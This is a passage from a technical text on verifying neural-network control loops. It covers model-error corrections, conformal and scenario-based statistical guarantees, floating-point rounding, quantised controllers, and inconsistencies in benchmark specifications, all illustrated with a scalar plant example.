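The true next state is then M(x, u) plus a correction of size at most δ. If the analyst adds this correction to the disturbance set, every enclosure for the model also contains the real trajectories, as long as the states and control inputs stay in D. The analyst can check this condition at each step of the proof.

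For example, suppose training produced the scalar plant 1.15x + u instead of 1.2x + u. With the original controller, the model's loop is 0.45x + w, whose long-run radius is 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. The real radius is 0.2, so analyzing the learned model alone would give a set that is too small. On the safe region, the two plants differ by at most 0.05 · 1.2 = 0.06. Adding this to the disturbance bound of 0.1 gives a radius of 0.16/0.55, or about 0.29, which covers the real loop.

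The correction has to be applied at every step. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* uses learned models to plan how a robot pushes a block, and lists sensing errors, modelling errors and outside disturbances as reasons why the true state may differ from the estimate. Its planning problem, however, represents all of this uncertainty as a box around the starting state. In the scalar model, a starting error of 0.06 shrinks to less than half at each step and soon disappears, while a model error of 0.06 at every step adds 0.11 to the long-run radius. The robot measures its state again before each new plan, which limits the effect of model error in practice. Even so, the guarantee that the computed sets contain the trajectories applies only to the model, not to the real system.

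An engineer usually has to estimate δ by comparing the model with measurements, but the worst-case error may be larger than the largest measured difference. Suppose the scalar plant receives an extra push, perhaps from a worn bearing, only when x lies in an interval of width 0.002. A thousand measurements at random states between −1.2 and 1.2 have a 43% chance of missing this interval. If they miss it, the measured error would be zero, however strong the push.

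Turning samples into a worst-case bound takes a Lipschitz constant, as it did for simulated runs. If the difference between plant and model has the constant L, and every state and input in D lies within a distance s of some sample, then

δ ≤ (largest measured difference) + L·s,

plus the measurement error. But L depends on the unknown plant, and friction that sets in suddenly may have no finite L. The number of samples also grows quickly. A grid of 100 points for each of four state variables and one control input has 10 billion points.

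The sampled states may also be unrepresentative, because a controller can repeatedly steer the plant into states that the training data hardly covers. Retraining the controller changes which states the loop visits, so an error estimate that was adequate for the old controller may fail for the new one.

### Statistical guarantees

Data can support a weaker, statistical claim about how often something happens. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* contrasts the formal guarantees of immrax with the statistical guarantees of the tool GoTube.

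Conformal prediction is a way to obtain such a claim without assumptions about the plant or the network. To find an error margin for a learned model, an engineer can proceed as follows:

1. Record 99 runs of the real system that played no part in training.
2. Give each run a score, the largest difference between the real and the predicted state at any step.
3. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the margin q.

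If a new run comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The score is therefore at most q with probability at least 95%. In general, a new score is at most the k-th smallest of n earlier scores with probability at least k/(n + 1). If the predicted trajectory, widened by q at every step, lies in the safe region, the new run is safe with at least that probability.

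The 95% is an average over the choice of the 99 runs as well as over the new run, so a particular set of 99 may well give a margin that covers only 92 or 93% of future runs. It is also an average over starting states, so the margin might hold from most of them and nearly always fail from a few. The score also has to cover the whole run, because a margin that holds with 95% probability at each of 50 steps may be exceeded at some step in most runs.

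Scenario sampling instead fits a set to random runs. Suppose an engineer draws N independent runs and computes the smallest box that contains all their final states. If the fitting problem is convex and has m free numbers, the probability that more than a share ε of future runs ends outside the box is at most

the sum over i from 0 to m − 1 of C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N runs. For an interval [−r, r] only r is free, and 13,809 runs reduce this probability to one in a million for ε = 0.001. A box in four dimensions has eight free numbers and needs about 29,000 runs. Neither figure depends on how many disturbances act during a run or how large the network is. Worst-case methods have no comparable advantage.

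Both methods depend on the distribution of the runs. The scalar loop with disturbances up to 0.7 can leave the safe region at step two, so its safety cannot be proved for the worst case. If the initial state and the two disturbances are independent and uniform, this happens in about 0.07% of runs, so the claim "at most one run in a thousand becomes unsafe within two steps" is true. If the disturbance has the same bounds but is drawn once and stays constant during the run, like a steady wind, 0.95% of runs become unsafe, 14 times as many.

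The best argument for accepting a statistical claim is that it can apply to the real system, including the camera and plant, rather than to a model. Such claims also suit applications in which engineers have to keep failures rare but cannot rule them out. Even a worst-case proof relies on statistics if its error bound comes from data, as in the taxiing aircraft example. Engineers can explicitly combine a statistical bound with a worst-case proof. If there is a 95% probability that the model error stays below δ throughout a run, and the proof covers every error up to δ, then the run is safe with at least 95% probability. The engineer has to calibrate δ with the same controller and on whole runs, because a bound that covers 99.68% of individual images does not give the probability that the error stays within it for a whole run.

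Sampling is impractical for verifying very small failure rates. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a billion fails takes about three billion runs without a failure. A guarantee that each run is safe with 95% probability would also permit an average of 50 failures a day in a fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day. The sampled distribution also doesn't cover new weather conditions that arise after the tests. A worst-case proof is better evidence when physics or design fixes the bounds, as with an actuator's limits. For perception and learned models, where the bounds come from data, a stated probability describes the evidence more accurately than the word "proved".

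### Rounding, quantisation and software errors

The mathematics of enclosures assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation. In ordinary double precision, 0.1 + 0.7 gives 0.7999999999999999. A tool that tests whether a bound is strictly below 0.8 would accept this sum, although the exact value is 0.8. Interval arithmetic avoids this error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. JuliaReach uses it to analyse the plant.

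A mixed-integer optimisation solver can also understate a maximum, because it usually stops when the best solution it has found is within a small gap of the bound it has proved. With a gap of 0.01%, a true maximum of 1.2 could appear as 1.19988. A sound tool has to use the proved bound instead of the best solution found, and allow for the solver's tolerances on the constraints.

The controller also introduces rounding error. The output layer of the unicycle's network sums about 500 terms, and the loop then subtracts 20 from the result. When the result is near 20, the standard worst-case bound on the rounding error in single precision is at least 0.0006, six times the disturbance of 0.0001 that the benchmark permits. Typical errors are much smaller, but a proof with a tiny disturbance set may not cover them. The remedy is to bound the difference between the exact and computed outputs and treat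 it as a disturbance on the control input.

The same remedy covers quantised networks, which store weights or outputs as low-precision numbers to save memory and time. Suppose the scalar controller can only output multiples of 0.5. Rounding to the nearest multiple changes its output by at most 0.25, so the radius follows r(t+1) = 0.5r(t) + 0.35 and tends to 0.7. The loop is still safe for all time, but it is no longer asymptotically stable. The state doesn't settle at zero, because the controller outputs 0 whenever |x| is below about 0.36, and the unstable plant then enlarges the state by 20% per step. When the added disturbance is too large for a proof, the analyst has to verify the quantised network itself.

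Converting a network from one file format to another can also change it. To run immrax, Akinwande and colleagues wrote a converter and checked that the converted networks agree with their own versions to within 0.0001. A strict proof about the original network would have to account for this difference too.

Errors in the description of a benchmark can have larger effects. For the two TORA controllers with the reach specification, Sasaki and colleagues give the control input as 11 times the network's output. Akinwande and colleagues use this formula only for the tanh controller; for the sigmoid one, they use 22 times the output minus 11. A sigmoid output lies between 0 and 1, so the first formula would allow control inputs from 0 to 11 and the second from −11 to 11. For the quadrotor, the competition requires the altitude to reach a range and remain there, while the formal definition in the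 CLIPPER paper only requires the quadrotor to be in that range at some step. Two correct proofs for benchmarks with the same name could therefore establish different claims. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that future competitions could use a single file that specifies the feedback connection, the control period and the specification.

A verifier is a large program that may contain mistakes. Simulation provides a simple test. If an accurately computed trajectory leaves an enclosure that should contain it, either the tool or its input is wrong. Agreement between tools that use different algorithms, as in the three proofs for the sampled pendulum, is stronger evidence, but it cannot reveal a mistake in a plant equation that they all share. A tool can also write out its enclosures and the bounds that justify each step. A much smaller program can then check that every set contains the successors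 of the one before it, so the proof no longer depends on the search that found it.
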